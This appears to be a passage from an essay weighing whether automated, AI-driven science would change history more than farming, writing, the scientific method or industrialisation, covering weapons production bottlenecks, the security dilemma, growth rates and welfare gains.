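If a handful of discoveries could change history by themselves, fewer bottlenecks would have to disappear than growth would require. A government can build a weapon that no business would pay for, and it doesn't have to convince millions of customers or meet a drug regulator's standard of safety. So the last premise of the case for automated science, that enough people use the discoveries for their way of life to change, matters much less here.

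Even if discovery were faster, people would still have to build and test what they discovered how to make. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, had worked out that an aircraft could carry a uranium bomb. The first test took place more than five years later. About nine-tenths of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. Faster thinking could have saved some of those years, such as by identifying the best production method at the start, but somebody would still have had to build the factories. Testing was less of an obstacle. The plutonium bomb needed a test, but the bomb used at Hiroshima had such a simple design that the Americans dropped it without testing one first.

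MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of drone swarms has the same gap. They calculate that ten billion insect-sized killer drones, more than one for every person on Earth, would fit into one large aircraft hangar. (They treat a box of 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32, so the drones would not quite fit.) But storing the drones is much easier than making them. The world produces roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and an industry of that size would need more than eight years to make ten billion small machines. An industrial explosion could greatly shorten this, but then the danger would depend on the same robots and factories as the growth.

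Software weapons need the least building. Biological weapons fall in between, because they require laboratory skill but no large factories. In Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners using AI models did not clearly gain that skill. The claim that fewer bottlenecks must be removed to create danger therefore seems right for some weapons and wrong for others. The history of one bomb can't show what share of an automated laboratory's inventions would be of each kind.

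Fear of a new weapon can also cause a war before anyone has built it. If one country expected a rival to have a perfect missile defence within a year, it might attack while its own missiles could still get through. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a form of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. The fear alone could prompt an attack, even if the defence would never have worked. Faster discovery would give governments more reasons for such fears, though they have had many similar ones since 1945 without attacking.

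### Farming, writing, the scientific method and industry

The claim that automated science would matter more than anything before it also depends on how much earlier developments mattered. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and historians dispute several of them.

| Development | Growth | Welfare | Irreversible change | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | many more people, hardly richer | perhaps worse at first | very large | new diseases, larger wars |
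| Writing | slow and indirect | slow and indirect | large | small in itself |
| Scientific method | small for over a century | very large, through medicine | large | made nuclear weapons possible |
| Industrialisation | first lasting rise in income per person | very large | large | mechanised war, climate change |

Ranking developments by how much they changed history requires a rule for assigning credit. If each development gets credit for everything that later depended on it, the oldest always ranks first. Automated science could then never outrank farming, whatever it achieved, because there would be no laboratories without farms to feed the scientists. A fairer rule is to compare the world after each development with the world as it would have been without it.

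Economists sometimes group major inventions together as general-purpose technologies instead of ranking them. Kishtainy gives steam power as an example, in contrast to a better bread oven, which only helps bakers. But David and Wright complain that the list now runs from the waterwheel to lasers, and that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Showing that automated science has wide uses would therefore not rank it above the other technologies on the list.

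Industrialisation set the benchmark for economic growth. Before it, almost everybody lived on the modern equivalent of $400 to $600 a year, according to the economist Steven Landsburg, quoted in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025). Then income per person in the West began to grow by about 0.75% a year, a rate that doubles income every 93 years. That looks slow today, but such growth was new and it continued. In the richest countries, income per person has since risen roughly a hundredfold.

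Another hundredfold rise in income would take about 245 years at the recent American growth rate of 1.9%, or 86 years at the 5.5% that ten times as much progress from research might bring. Automated science could therefore match the growth from industrialisation without causing an explosion, but it would have to sustain the faster rate for a lifetime while ideas got harder to find. To match the gain in welfare as well, the extra income would have to improve people's lives as much as it did the first time. Going from $500 a year to $50,000 meant enough food and children who survived. Apart from better health and longer life, it is hard to think of anything as valuable that going from $50,000 to $5 million could bring.

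The scientific method is the closest comparison to automated discovery, because it also changed how people make discoveries. Its history suggests that the economic effects could be slow. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, but incomes did not begin their lasting rise until a century or more later, and historians still argue about how much science contributed to the early factories.

If machines only made discoveries a century before people would have made them anyway, the benefit to those alive in the meantime would be enormous. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a complete cure that came fifty years earlier would spare some 500 million people that death. But by 2200 the world might look much as it would have without the machines. To matter more than the scientific method over such a period, automated science would have to find things that people would never have found,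 or make discoveries so fast that it changed what people did with them. Asymmetric acceleration is an argument for the second possibility.

Farming changed what nearly everybody did all day, where they lived and who ruled them, and once populations had grown, they could not go back to hunting and gathering. Automated science would match this if it ended ageing or helped machines take over nearly all work. Many useful inventions would fall short if people still worked, aged and governed themselves as they do now, even if the inventions made them much richer.

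Some of the largest changes in history came from outside science. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the most consequential intellectual developments of the last thousand years includes the steam engine and calculus, but also democracy, the abolition of slavery, feminism and universal human rights. Machines might propose better political ideas too, but no experiment could show that slavery was wrong, and people had to be persuaded or forced to give it up.

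To be the most dangerous development in history, automated science would have to surpass nuclear weapons, which have not destroyed civilisation so far. If it led to human extinction, it would be the most consequential development in history by any measure, even if the economy had never grown faster than it does now. A single sufficiently destructive technology could cause extinction, but only if someone or something used it and every defence failed.
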